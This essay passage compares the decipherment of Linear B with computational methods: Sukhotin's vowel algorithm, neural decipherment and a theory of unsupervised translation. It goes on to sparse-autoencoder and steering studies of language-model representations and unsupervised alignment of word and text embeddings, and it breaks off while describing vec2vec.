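Linguists have turned some of these steps into procedures that a computer can follow. The Russian linguist Boris Sukhotin's *Optimization Algorithms of Deciphering as the Elements of a Linguistic Theory* (1988) describes such a procedure as a set of possible solutions, a score for each, and a method of finding the one with the best score. Ventris's work on the grid fits this description. The possible solutions are the ways of arranging the signs in rows and columns, and an arrangement scores higher the more links between signs it agrees with.

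Sukhotin's best-known algorithm, which dates from 1962, sorts the letters of an unknown alphabet into vowels and consonants. It relies on the tendency of vowels and consonants to alternate:

1. Treat every letter as a consonant, and count how often each one stands next to a different letter.
2. Call the letter with the highest count a vowel.
3. From the count of each remaining letter, subtract twice the number of times it stands next to the new vowel.
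4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining letter has a count above zero.

In the word *salami*, the counts are 4 for a, 2 each for l and m, and 1 each for s and i. So a becomes a vowel, and the new counts are –2 for l, 0 for m, –1 for s and 1 for i. Then i becomes a vowel, which leaves no positive counts, so the method stops with the correct vowels, a and i.

The word *potato* gives a different result. The counts are 4 for t, 3 for o, 2 for a and 1 for p, so the algorithm labels t a vowel, and then p. It separates the vowels from the consonants correctly but swaps the two labels. Longer texts usually prevent this because the most common letter in an alphabet is nearly always a vowel, but the text doesn't contain that general fact about languages.

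Thaine and Penn (2017), in *Vowel and Consonant Classification through Spectral Decomposition*, compared Sukhotin's algorithm with their own method on 26 writing systems. Their method records which letters can appear between each pair of neighbours, then divides the letters into the two groups that best account for the differences. It classified 97.45 per cent of the letters correctly, and Sukhotin's classified 94.34 per cent. Their method needed about 500 different words, or 4,000 words of running text. It does not identify which group contains the vowels, so they assume that the most common letter is a vowel. This was true of every system they tested except Vietnamese, where the most common letter is n.

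Rare letters cause most of the errors. The Leipzig Corpora Collection's *Vowels and consonants according to Sukhotin's algorithm* (2024) lists, for French, what share of each letter's neighbours are consonants, and counts a letter as a vowel if the share is at least half. The common letters are clear, with 85 per cent for e and 83 for a, against 38 for t and 29 for r. But the rare vowels à and ï have only 48 and 43 per cent, so they are wrongly counted as consonants.

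This algorithm would not work on Linear B, because most of its signs stand for a consonant and a vowel together. The nearest equivalent is Ventris's count of the signs that begin words, which he used to identify the plain vowels.

A later program attempted the step from signs to Greek. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, took 919 Linear B words and their Greek equivalents from a modern word list and removed the information about which went with which. The program had to match them up again. It alternated between two tasks:

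- A neural network learned to rewrite a series of Linear B signs as Greek letters, using the current guesses about which words matched.
- A second procedure compared the network's spellings with the real Greek words and chose new matches for all the words at once, so that as few letters as possible had to change and each word was used only once.

The program correctly matched 84.7 per cent of the words. In a harder test, the Greek list contained only 455 names of places, gods and people, so about half the Linear B words had no match. Luo and colleagues meant this to imitate the role of place names in the decipherment. The program correctly matched 67.3 per cent of the names.

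This is a strong result for one step, but the program had a great deal of help. Its input specified that the language was Greek and where each word began and ended. Even in the harder version, its Greek list contained only words that scholars had already found on the tablets. Ventris had no such list, only a handful of Cretan names that might appear there.

The design also drew on historical linguistics, assuming that related words keep their sounds in the same order, that matching signs occur in similar surroundings, and that each word has roughly one partner. For Linear B, Luo and colleagues added that one sign usually corresponds to two Greek letters. They measured how much such assumptions mattered on Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language of Syria that the program matched to Hebrew. The full program got 65.9 per cent right. Accuracy fell to zero when they removed either the part that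 kept the sounds in order or a direct connection between each sign and the letter it should produce. It fell to 8.6 per cent when they removed the procedure for matching all the words at once.

Zenil and Uthamacumaran worked on an earlier stage, the layout of texts that nobody can read. They checked their method on the Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers broadcast into space in 1974 as a string of 1,679 ones and zeros, and it correctly found that the picture is 23 columns wide. It did much worse with khipu, the knotted-cord records of the Andes. When they hid which cord each smaller cord hung from, the method recovered 8.75 per cent of the connections, against 7.87 per cent by chance. They distinguish this reconstruction from reading. One limit of the method is that reversing a text hardly changes the length of the shortest program that could generate it, so this measure alone cannot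 show which way a scribe wrote.

### A world in common

All of these methods assume that writer and reader have a lot in common. Evans could recognise a horse on a tablet because he had seen horses, and Kober could separate the lists of women from the lists of men because people still draw the two differently. The scribes also recorded what a modern reader would expect a palace to record, such as workers, grain, wheels and pots.

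Shannon mentioned an extreme case in which this would not hold. If someone intercepted a message between "Martian invaders", he wrote, any estimate of what it was likely to say would be so uncertain as to be "devoid of significance". Nobody could then estimate D, so the formula for the unicity distance would be useless. Scholars interested in messages from extraterrestrial civilisations have studied ancient scripts for comparison. NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) includes Richard Saint-Gelais's chapter "Beyond Linear B" and a chapter by Ben Finney and Jerry Bentley on lessons from the Greek and Maya cases.

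*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) analyzes when translation is possible without any text in both languages. It defines a translator's error as the share of texts it translates differently from an imaginary perfect translator, such as a mermaid who speaks both English and sperm whale. The learner sees none of the perfect translations. It has a collection of whale texts and an estimate of how plausible any English text would be as a translation, and it chooses the translator whose results are the most plausible overall.

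A small example with Welsh and English shows how this can work. The Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. The English ones say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". That leaves three Welsh words to match with four English animals, and only one of the 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible matchings fits. In the English sentences, only sharks eat their own kind, so *siarc* is "shark". The other animal that sharks eat is salmon, so *eog* is "salmon". Salmon eat herring, so *bennog* is "herring".

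In general, if the source language has r things to talk about and the target language has n, there are n!/(n − r)! ways to match them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the error of the chosen translator is at most a constant times

(log n) / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

Here m is the number of source sentences, and d is the average number of facts about each thing, such as what it eats. The common ground, α, measures how much the two languages agree on these facts, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement).

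More text shrinks only the second part of the formula. Halving α makes the first part four times as large, and the only remedy is a richer language, in which each thing takes part in more facts. With no common ground, the formula gives no guarantee, however much text there is. As in the relabelling argument, a pattern of facts can identify its subjects only if the reader's world contains a similar pattern. Tests on small artificial languages agreed with the theory, with the translators improving as the common ground grew and as the source language covered more things.

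A second model drops the assumption that sentences are built from parts. The two languages only have to rule out some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". If α now stands for the share of possible texts that both rule out, |Θ| for the number of possible translators and |T| for the number of possible source texts, the error is at most a constant times

ln |Θ| / (α × min(m, |T|))

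As in Shannon's formula, the text needed grows with the logarithm of the number of keys and shrinks as each piece of text rules out more of them. The full version of the theorem includes the constants, so we can apply it to the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ labellings of the grid. Even if half of all texts were nonsense, a guarantee of less than 10 per cent error would take about 4,700 texts, twice as many as Ventris had. This does not show that Ventris was lucky, because the theorem covers the worst case and ignores everything that makes real texts easier to decipher, such as names and pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in every case.

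A further problem is how anyone would know that a translation had succeeded. Two beings might talk through a translator that was wrong throughout, and both might find the conversation natural. The people who checked Ventris's readings had some protection against this because they could compare the words with pictures and numbers, as on the tripod tablet.

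## Regular structure inside neural networks

Kober and Ventris had to work with whatever tablets had survived. Researchers who study a neural network have a large advantage, because they know which text produced each of its internal states and can change a state to see what happens to the output.

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then adds to these numbers, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. A token's list at a particular layer is its representation at that layer. Each list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-2-7b.

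### States with their text attached

The numbers by themselves mean as little to us as the signs of Linear B meant to Arthur Evans. But a researcher can run any sentence through the model and record the numbers for every token, so a pattern that appears whenever the text mentions a horse is easy to notice. The scribes gave Kober similar help when they drew a horse beside a word, but they did this only for things the palace counted. The researcher also doesn't need word dividers, since each representation belongs to one token.

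Researchers alter the states in three main ways:

- Ablation removes part of a representation, to see what the model can no longer do.
- Patching copies part of a representation from one text into the model while it processes another.
- Steering pushes a representation in a chosen direction, to see whether the output changes as expected.

No decipherer could run an experiment like this. If Cowley could have changed 70-42 to 70-54 on a tablet in 1927 and watched whether a palace official then fetched boys or girls, one trial would have settled an argument that lasted until 1951.

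Interventions also show whether the model uses a pattern. A pattern in the numbers might accompany every plural noun and still have no effect on the next word the model predicts. If researchers remove (ablate) the pattern and the output stays the same, the model probably wasn't using it. These experiments require access to the model's internals, so most researchers use openly released models, which are usually much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

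### Is there a list of signs?

Everyone who worked on Linear B after 1947 could start from Bennett's list of signs. The simplest equivalent in a network would be its neurons, the individual numbers in a representation, but most neurons do not stand for one thing. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier finding of a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

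The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Three features can share two numbers if their directions are A = (1, 0), B = (–0.5, 0.87) and C = (–0.5, –0.87). To measure how much of A a state contains, we multiply the state by A, number by number, and add the results. We score B and C the same way. If only A is active, the scores are 1 for A and –0.5 for B and C, so it is clear which feature is active. If A and B are both active, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and –1. But if all three are active, they add up to (0, 0), and every score is 0. So superposition works only if few features are active at once.

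A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list, and training adjusts the list to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x – x̂‖² + λS(f)

Here x is the original representation and x̂ is the autoencoder's copy, so the first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. S(f) grows as more features become active or as their activity gets stronger, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Once researchers have the list of features, they look at the texts that activate each one and name it after what those texts have in common, or have a language model write the description.

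Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether such a list is complete and whether its entries are basic units. They compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features. They matched features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the list of 1,536 features, 657 had no match above 0.7 in the list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these to the smaller autoencoder generally improved its copies, so the shorter list had missed information.

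Longer lists also contain combinations of simpler features. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A short list can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A longer list can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The loss penalises active features, so it favours the longer list even though it adds nothing new. Writing systems have the same trade-off. A syllabary needs many more signs than an alphabet, but *ko-no-so* takes three signs instead of six letters.

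To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on a large autoencoder's 49,152 feature directions. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so they were not a list of basic units either.

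The list also depends on chance, because an autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same model and the same data, in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7 on each of two measures.

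| Model | Features in the list | Shared between two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | About 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% |

With nine seeds on the smaller model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical list still appeared in no other list. Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other list responded to stray characters inside longer words.

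Other results are more favourable to sparse autoencoders. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose also mention earlier work, with shorter lists and an older design, in which more than 90 per cent of features matched. In their own tests, the older design was more stable and longer training increased the overlap. But longer lists reduced it, so bigger autoencoders alone are unlikely to solve the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

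Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear under a new seed. The stable features contributed most to both reconstructing the representations and preserving the model's predictions. Unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling, but together they filled much the same region of the space each time. Similarly, two surveyors can divide the same field with lines at different angles, so that no line on one plan matches a line on the other.

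Bennett's problem was easier because it had a right answer. The scribes had learned a fixed set of signs, so two editors who disagreed about whether sign 18 was a form of sign 17 could not both be right. Nobody knows whether a network has a fixed set of features, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size of the feature list to suit the task. An unstable list would be a serious problem for a grid, because the links between signs have to recur. But Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that the stable features might be enough.

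### Differences that repeat

Kober noticed that many pairs of words changed in the same way. In a network the equivalent is a difference vector, the result of subtracting one word's representation from another's, number by number. Here are three nouns with invented representations of two numbers each:

| Noun | Singular | Plural | Plural minus singular |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | (3, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, 2) |
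| horse | (8, 2) | (9, 4) | (1, 2) |
| wheel | (1, 6) | (2, 8) | (1, 2) |

The difference is always (1, 2), so on a graph the lines from singular to plural are parallel. If "chariot" is (6, 7), we can predict that "chariots" is near (7, 9). In a real model the differences are never exactly equal, so researchers look for the word closest to the predicted point. The difference is also the same whichever noun we start from, which matches the other half of Kober's argument, much as signs 36 and 57 ended words with different stems.

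The prediction can succeed for the wrong reason. With the numbers above, "chariots" at (7, 9) is already the word nearest to "chariot" at (6, 7), so adding nothing would give the same answer. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that this happened in the word lists of the time, which gave each word a single fixed position. Taking the nearest neighbour gave the right plural 70 per cent of the time, and subtracting the difference instead of adding it still gave the right plural 45 per cent of the time. Kober had worried about *gentian* and *gentile* for a similar reason.

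Parallel differences can also mislead. As *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains, countries may occupy one region of the space and capitals another, just because writers use the two kinds of word differently. The line from France to Beijing would then point in roughly the same direction as the line from France to Paris. So a fair test has to check whether the differences within correct pairs are more alike than those within shuffled pairs.

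Newer experiments have found better evidence by looking at only part of each representation. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched the features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, for sets of four points that formed a parallelogram, such as man, woman, king and queen. Their first search found "mostly noise". They examined the model's own representations to find out why, and found that the largest source of variation was word length, which is unrelated to meaning.

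An invented example shows how this hides a pattern. Suppose the first two numbers carry meaning and the third is the length of the word:

| Pair | First word | Second word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Vienna | (2, 1, 7) | (4, 2, 6) | (2, 1, –1) |
| Switzerland, Bern | (1, 3, 11) | (3, 4, 4) | (2, 1, –7) |

The two differences have a cosine similarity of only 0.67, but without the third number they are identical. Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions in which known groups differ most relative to the variation within each group. This made the parallelograms much clearer. However, the method requires a list of pairs that share a relation, which Kober did not have. It is therefore better at confirming a relation that researchers already suspect than at finding one.

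In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) built two filters from the weights of 80 parts of Llama-2-7b, some of which copy the meanings of earlier words and others their exact spelling. One filter picks out the meaning from each representation, and the other picks out the spelling. With the meaning filter, calculations such as *Athens – Greece + China* gave the right word 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent with the full representation. The test was stricter than usual because the starting words counted as possible answers, but the only competitors were other words from the same task. The spelling filter worked better for *coding – code + dance = dancing*. Plural nouns worked with both filters, but verb forms like *searches* worked only with the spelling filter.

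Some relations can't work this way. If adding the same difference led from *possible* to *impossible* and back again, that difference would have to equal its own negative, which only zero does.

Different grammatical categories can also produce the same change in form. English adds *-s* to plural nouns and to verbs after *he* or *she*. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) tested this in a program trained to recognise words from the internal states of Wav2Vec, a speech model. A difference taken from noun plurals also predicted the verb forms, and using the wrong category moved the correct word only about 7 places down the ranking on average. In Wav2Vec's own states, the drop was about 35 places, although these states gave worse predictions overall. Ventris had likewise confused nouns and verbs that ended in sign 41.

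Kober's table also assumed that all her words belonged to one declension. The matching assumption for networks is that the difference between two forms is the same for every noun, so that *domini* minus *dominus* equals *servi* minus *servus*. But *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) cites work showing that English plural differences vary with the kind of thing the noun names. Averaging over all nouns would hide this variation, so a researcher would do better to sort them by kind first.

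### Grammar shared between languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for grammatical features in Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each language and each property, such as plural or past tense, they trained a simple classifier to detect the property from the model's representations. They found the 32 sparse autoencoder features that influenced each classifier most and compared these sets between languages.

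Different languages shared up to half of the features in a set. The overlap was greater for properties that more languages have, such as number, and was about the same in both models. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

Ablation supported this result. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that influenced the classifiers in at least two languages, the classifiers' accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent. These experiments show which features the classifiers depended on, but the model may depend on different ones when it writes.

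They therefore also steered the model while it translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising a single feature was often enough to change a present tense to a past one, or a masculine pronoun to a feminine one, and usually left other properties alone. For some properties, one feature was not enough. The researchers also had to choose a strength for each property and language. This was often higher than any value the feature reaches naturally, and very high values made the model repeat itself or write nonsense. Raising a feature beyond its natural range shows what it can do, which is weaker evidence than showing what it normally does. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that simple difference vectors have steered models better than autoencoder features in other tests.

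Different properties shared about 14 per cent of their features on average, but singular and masculine shared 41 per cent. The larger overlap is expected because many languages mark both with one ending. Kober also struggled at first to tell gender from number in the word for "total". Brinkmann and colleagues had a grammatical description of every word in their texts, but could still only partly separate gender from number.

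Some grammatical features are not shared across languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists several that respond mostly to Russian endings for case, number and gender, though some also respond to other Slavic languages. One model could have both general features for "plural" and specific ones for the spelling of a Russian plural. The language-specific features are closer to what a decipherer studies, because a tablet shows the written endings but not the grammatical categories they mark.

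### Attributes that vary independently

Ventris could draw his grid because each sign combined a consonant and a vowel that varied independently. A network could have a similar structure if one group of directions represented one property and another group, at right angles to the first, represented a different one. Researchers could then change one property without affecting the other, just as moving along a row of the grid changes the vowel but keeps the consonant.

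This would also take fewer dimensions. Three points at equal distances from each other fit in a plane, four need a third dimension, and so on, so 65 unrelated signs, all equally far apart, would need 64 dimensions. If the consonant and the vowel had separate spaces, the thirteen consonants (counting "none") would need 12 dimensions and the five vowels 4, for a total of 16.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network finds such an arrangement by itself. They built an artificial language from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three processes each choose one of three symbols and the other two each choose one of four, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. Each combination had its own number, as arbitrary as Bennett's numbers for the signs. The researchers trained small transformers, the type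 of network behind today's language models, to predict the next number. Nothing in the training data marked the numbers as combinations.

The networks still learned to represent the parts separately. After training, the representations of the 432 numbers at the network's input used about 12 dimensions, which is what separate spaces for the five symbols need (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3). To predict well, a network must also track the state of each process. Tracking the processes separately takes only 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 242. In the trained networks, 11 dimensions covered 95 per cent of the variation, and larger networks with plenty of room gave similar results. The spaces were nearly at right angles to each other.

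Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the numbers with random ones. This links the processes, so tracking them separately loses some information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training, and added more later only if the replacements were common enough to make the extra dimensions worthwhile. A network can therefore have independent parts even when the data do not quite divide that way.

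This is the closest counterpart to the grid, but it was not a decipherment, because Shai and colleagues had written the five processes themselves and used that knowledge to locate each one in the network. Ventris had to work out which signs belonged together. They say that finding such spaces without knowing the parts beforehand will take new tools. But because researchers know the text, once they found such a space they could name its rows and columns by seeing what changes in the text when a state moves through it.

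Real language models represent at least some attributes independently. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 times and seven days, and recorded the model's representation of the day. The results form a table of 22 rows and seven columns, much like the grid used to decipher Linear B. One direction mostly encoded the hour, and a plane almost at right angles to it encoded the day. Of the variation between hours, 99.8 per cent lay outside that plane.

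### Circles

Sparse autoencoders treat each feature as a single direction, which a representation can contain more or less of. Some properties don't fit this, the standard example being days of the week. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be furthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B instead arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. In Mistral, a cluster of autoencoder features identified the plane of the circle, so features can reveal a circle together even if none does alone.

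The same work had suggested that positions between the days on the circle are meaningful, with early morning on Tuesday lying slightly towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues found this shift too, but it was never more than about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the day about as far. Steering Llama-3.1-8B halfway to the next day changed the train time it predicted by about a minute at most. An equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed the predicted time by one to two hours.

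Gupta and colleagues also tried sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The representation stayed in line with one of the two days instead of moving to a point between them, but it shifted towards the centre of the circle, by 21 to 27 per cent when the days were equally likely. The researchers conclude that the model has seven separate states, which they call spokes, that happen to form a circle.

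In ordinary web text, the representations of one weekday were spread out almost as widely as the gap between neighbouring days. Most of the spread came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each day at the end of the same text and subtracted the average, the spread fell by about two-thirds, leaving seven clear clusters. Bennett had a similar problem when he sorted the handwriting of different scribes, but he could not have a scribe write the same tablet repeatedly. Weekdays may be a special case, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues left continuous properties, such as colour, for later work.

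A circle would also be convenient for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a small network trained to add numbers that start again from zero after a certain point, like hours on a clock. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles, so a sum that goes past the end returns to the start. It was natural to expect a language model to use its circle of months the same way to answer "What month is six months after August?"

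Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked what month is six months after August, it instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February. They tested this by patching in both directions. When they copied the internal state for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered February. When they copied the state for six months after August into an ordinary sum, it often answered 14 (or, for some reason, 114), and never a month. The circle for the answer didn't appear until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two numbers at layer 18.

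The model computes the sum using circles that represent ordinary numbers. On a circle that repeats every 5, the number 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, and on one that repeats every 10 it is in the same place as 4. The model combines circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 to tell the numbers apart. Feucht and colleagues traced most of this computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, which do the same job for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

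Someone who had seen only the circle of months would have had good reason to think that the model used it for adding. Kober was in a similar position when she took her triplets for cases of a noun, but Feucht and colleagues could check by experiment. Patching also showed why the model got some months questions wrong. In 63 per cent of the trials on such questions, it had reached the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October) but had then failed to turn it into a month.

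## Matching representations without paired examples

Researchers who study a neural network usually know which text produced each representation. If they had only the representations, they would be in much the same position as Ventris in February 1952, when he had a grid but no reliable sounds. They could see which items were alike, but not what any of them meant. A thief who copies a database of embeddings is in a similar position. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a whole word, text or picture, and items with similar meanings get similar numbers.

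### Why distances don't give meanings

Here are invented embeddings for three words, before and after a quarter turn around the point (0, 0):

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| horse | (4, 1) | (–1, 4) |
| cow | (3, 2) | (–2, 3) |
| wheel | (–1, 5) | (–5, –1) |

Horse and cow are 1.4 apart in both columns, cow and wheel are 5 apart, and horse and wheel are 6.4 apart. Rotating the points by any angle or reflecting them leaves these distances unchanged. A program that compares words only by distance would work equally well with either column, so nobody could tell from the distances which one the model had used. Similarly, swapping the n and t rows of the grid changes how words sound but none of the counts.

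The distances between embeddings do show the overall shape of the set. If someone understands another set with the same shape, they can rotate one set until it fits the other, then use the known meanings to interpret the embeddings that line up with them. Unsupervised alignment does this without examples of matching items. The shape must be irregular, because five words spaced evenly around a circle would fit a second set of five equally well in several positions.

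### Guess, match and refine

Suppose every word is the same distance from the centre, so that we can describe it by its direction alone, in degrees. One model has learned five English words, and another, trained only on Italian, has learned five Italian ones:

- dog 0°, cat 20°, horse 50°, boat 140°, house 230°
- *cane* 101°, *gatto* 118°, *cavallo* 154°, *barca* 238°, *casa* 331°

The Italian words mean the same as the English ones, in the same order, but the procedure uses only the numbers:

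1. Guess how far to turn the Italian words.
2. Find the nearest English word to each Italian word, and the nearest Italian word to each English word. Keep a pair only if each word is the other's nearest.
3. Turn the Italian words by the average gap between the pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the pairs stop changing.

If the guess is to turn the Italian words back by 80°, this happens:

| Turned back by | Pairs kept, with the gap in each | Average gap |
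|---|---|---|
| 80° | *cane*–cat 1°, *gatto*–horse –12°, *barca*–boat 18°, *casa*–house 21° | 7° |
| 87° | *cane*–cat –6°, *cavallo*–horse 17°, *barca*–boat 11°, *casa*–house 14° | 9° |
| 96° | *cane*–dog 5°, *gatto*–cat 2°, *cavallo*–horse 8°, *barca*–boat 2°, *casa*–house 5° | 4° |
| 100° | The same five pairs | Under 1° |

Half the pairs in the first row are wrong, but the procedure still reaches the right answer because "boat" and "house" have no close neighbours to be confused with, and they move the rotation in the right direction.

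The procedure does not recover from a worse starting guess. If we start by turning the words back by 10°, it pairs *cane* with horse, *cavallo* with boat, *barca* with house and *casa* with dog. It then moves to 11° and stops, because the gaps now cancel out. The words in two of these wrong pairs are only 3° apart, so a close match for a few words is poor evidence. But the words in the other two pairs are 40° apart, and the overall fit is clearly worse than at 100°, so even someone who knew no Italian could tell which answer was better.

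Real word embeddings have many more dimensions. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, used 300, and a rotation in 300 dimensions has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 independent angles, far too many to search exhaustively. To find a starting guess, they trained a discriminator to tell the rotated word vectors of one language from the word vectors of the other, while adjusting the rotation to make the discriminator fail. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the two clouds of points roughly overlap. This step used only the 50,000 most frequent words of each language, because embeddings of rare words are less accurate.

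For refinement they kept pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, as in the example. They then found the rotation W that brings the paired words closest together:

W = argmin ‖WX – Y‖

Here the columns of X are the embeddings of words in one language, and the columns of Y are the embeddings of their partners in the other. This is the Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution, so the refinement itself needs no guessing.

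One further problem comes from hubs, words that lie close to a great many others and so turn up as everyone's nearest neighbour. Conneau and colleagues replaced the cosine similarity between a word x and a possible translation y with

2 cos(x, y) – r(x) – r(y)

where r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. Suppose a hub scores 0.70 with x and the right word scores 0.65. If r is 0.6 for x, 0.72 for the hub and 0.50 for the right word, the new scores are 0.08 for the hub and 0.20 for the right word.

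They also needed to choose between runs without a dictionary, so they translated the 10,000 most frequent words and averaged the similarity between each word and its supposed translation. In the example above, this average is 0.999 at 100° and 0.87 at 11°. In an experiment where they had the correct translations, this average rose and fell with the true accuracy.

### Languages that did not match

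With English and Spanish, the method did slightly better than a rotation fitted to 5,000 known word pairs, but it did worse with Russian and Chinese. The results may not generalize, because almost all the languages tested were either close to English or had simple word forms, and most of the embeddings came from Wikipedia.

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on other languages. They also tried starting from words spelled the same in both languages, which are easy to collect. The table gives the percentage of test words each method translated correctly.

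| English to | No pairs | With pairs | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7 | 81.4 | Conneau and colleagues |
| Russian | 44.0 | 51.7 | Conneau and colleagues |
| Chinese | 32.5 | 42.7 | Conneau and colleagues |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | Søgaard and colleagues |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | Søgaard and colleagues |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | Søgaard and colleagues |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | Søgaard and colleagues |
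| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | Søgaard and colleagues |

Accuracy in matching English with Finnish stayed at zero even with a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words, about as large as the English one. But Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, could be matched with 30 per cent accuracy. Finnish has more than ten grammatical cases, so one English noun corresponds to many Finnish words, and the two sets of points have different shapes.

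Even for English and Spanish, the method failed when the two sets of embeddings came from different training algorithms, or when one came from parliamentary debates and the other from medical documents. Søgaard and colleagues also found that the nearest-neighbour patterns of the ten most common English nouns differed from those of their German translations. The method worked better for language pairs whose patterns were more alike (a correlation of about 0.89).

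Despite the zeros, about one run in ten on Estonian, Finnish and Greek did as well as the runs on Turkish, so a usable match existed and the method usually failed to find it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, reached a similar diagnosis for pairs such as English and Japanese, where accuracy was also 0 per cent. The starting guess was too poor for refinement to improve, as with the guess of 10° above. The identically spelled words solved this by supplying a small amount of outside evidence, much of it probably proper names, from which the rest could be worked out using the structure, as Amnisos and Knossos did for Ventris.

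### Translating between embedding models

Modern embedding models represent whole passages, and each model uses its own coordinates. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether someone with only an unknown model's embeddings could translate them into the coordinates of a model they can run.

Their program, vec2vec, uses small neural networks instead of a rotation. It turns each embedding into a shared intermediate form and then into the coordinates of the other model. The training data were embeddings of a million passages from each model, with no passage in both sets. As well as discriminators like those of Conneau and colleagues, training used three requirements:

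- Turning an embedding into the shared form and back again must return the original.
- Translating it into the other model's coordinates and back must also return the original.
- The similarities between embeddings must stay the same after translation.

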